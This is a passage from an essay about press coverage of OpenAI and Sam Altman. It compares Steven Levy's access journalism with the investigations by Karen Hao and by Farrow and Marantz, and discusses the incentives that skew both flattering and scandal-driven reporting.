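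Like Levy, Hao started with an invitation, and she spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 for *MIT Technology Review*. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, that the company tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met. When she asked why it should spend billions on this problem rather than another, Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, paused for about 12 seconds. Her 2020 profile described a non-profit that was secretive despite preaching transparency. She said on Democracy Now! that OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years. She had to find other sources, and eventually interviewed more than 250 people for the book.

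Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz got access to Altman for their *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said they had spoken to him more than a dozen times. They also interviewed over a hundred people close to him and, according to Tech Brew, drew on hundreds of pages of undisclosed documents, including Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei. They found a long accumulation of episodes, some of them trivial, rather than one conclusive piece of evidence. Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on Altman for basic truthfulness.

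According to Farrow, Altman works out what the person he is talking to wants and says he wants it too. If that is right, longer interviews with Altman won't help much, and a reporter needs to find people who heard him say something different elsewhere. David Remnick, *The New Yorker*'s editor, said his 2023 interview with Altman had been like "interviewing a cloud", and he came away unhappy with himself. Levy had the same trouble that year when he pressed Altman on AGI.

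Some warning signs were public when Levy spoke. Hao's profile had come out three years earlier. In June 2023, a month after Altman told Congress that he wanted to work with government to prevent harm, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had secretly lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. Levy praised the value of Altman's world tour in his C_NCENTRATE interview without mentioning the lobbying, though the interviewer didn't ask about it.

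Much of the rest had already happened but was hard to discover. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, begins its account of the board's distrust in winter 2022. Former employees had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened their vested equity if they criticised the company. One former employee, Jacob Hilton, said his agreement also barred him from disclosing that it existed, so a reporter who called former employees in 2023 could have got no answers and not known why.

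Other evidence, including Toner's paper, appeared only after Levy's interview. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Marantz said that in 2026 Altman publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon while privately negotiating for the same contract.

It would therefore be unfair to blame Levy for failing to foresee the dismissal. The later accounts don't contradict what he said, because someone can be devoted to a mission and still mislead the people around him. Hao's reporting supports Levy's impression that many people at OpenAI are sincere. Fortune (2025) quoted a researcher from her book who said that Sutskever and others believed AGI would bring "a rapture". But a promise about safety is reliable only if the person making it is honest, and in the interview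 Levy vouched for Altman's commitment, not his candour.

### When reporters look for wrongdoing

Reporters who look for misconduct have their own incentives to get things wrong. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist with a master's degree in computer science, described the incentives behind both flattering and critical coverage in an essay that Nieman Lab republished in 2024. A writer profiling a promising new company may end up with no story after asking too many sceptical questions, which helps explain how Elizabeth Holmes of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos got onto magazine covers. A writer pursuing a scandal can also lose the story by finding an innocent explanation. Lee's examples include a *Washington Post* article that reported a rising number of fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot but left out how many miles the cars had driven with it on.

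Days after Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a discovery called Q* that they said could threaten humanity. Lee complained that the article didn't give readers enough context to tell what Q* was or whether the alarm made sense. Toner later disputed that a technical advance had frightened the board into dismissing Altman. The directors seem to have dismissed him because they no longer believed what he told them.

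Critical books contain mistakes too. In November 2025, Hao acknowledged an error in her published book after outsiders checked her facts, according to *Empire of AI*, an encyclopedia article about the book.

Even an accurate investigation can be too narrow. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), a blog post about the *New Yorker* article, objected that the writers focused so much on Altman's flaws that they neglected what was happening in the industry. Hao similarly told Cadwalladr that people obsess over whether Altman is a good or bad person, but that replacing him with someone better would not solve the problem, which is that a few executives make decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold them to account. On that view, whether Levy was too generous to Altman matters less than either side thinks.

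Farrow and Marantz also had to deal with accusations that were false or too poorly supported to print. Farrow said he got nearly a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals. He also said that opponents of Altman were circulating dossiers of lurid claims about his private life, some through intermediaries paid by Musk. The reporters spent months on these claims, found no evidence for the most serious one, and said so in the article. Farrow thought the false stories had made the real criticisms harder to see. His checking included frank conversations with Altman, which required access.
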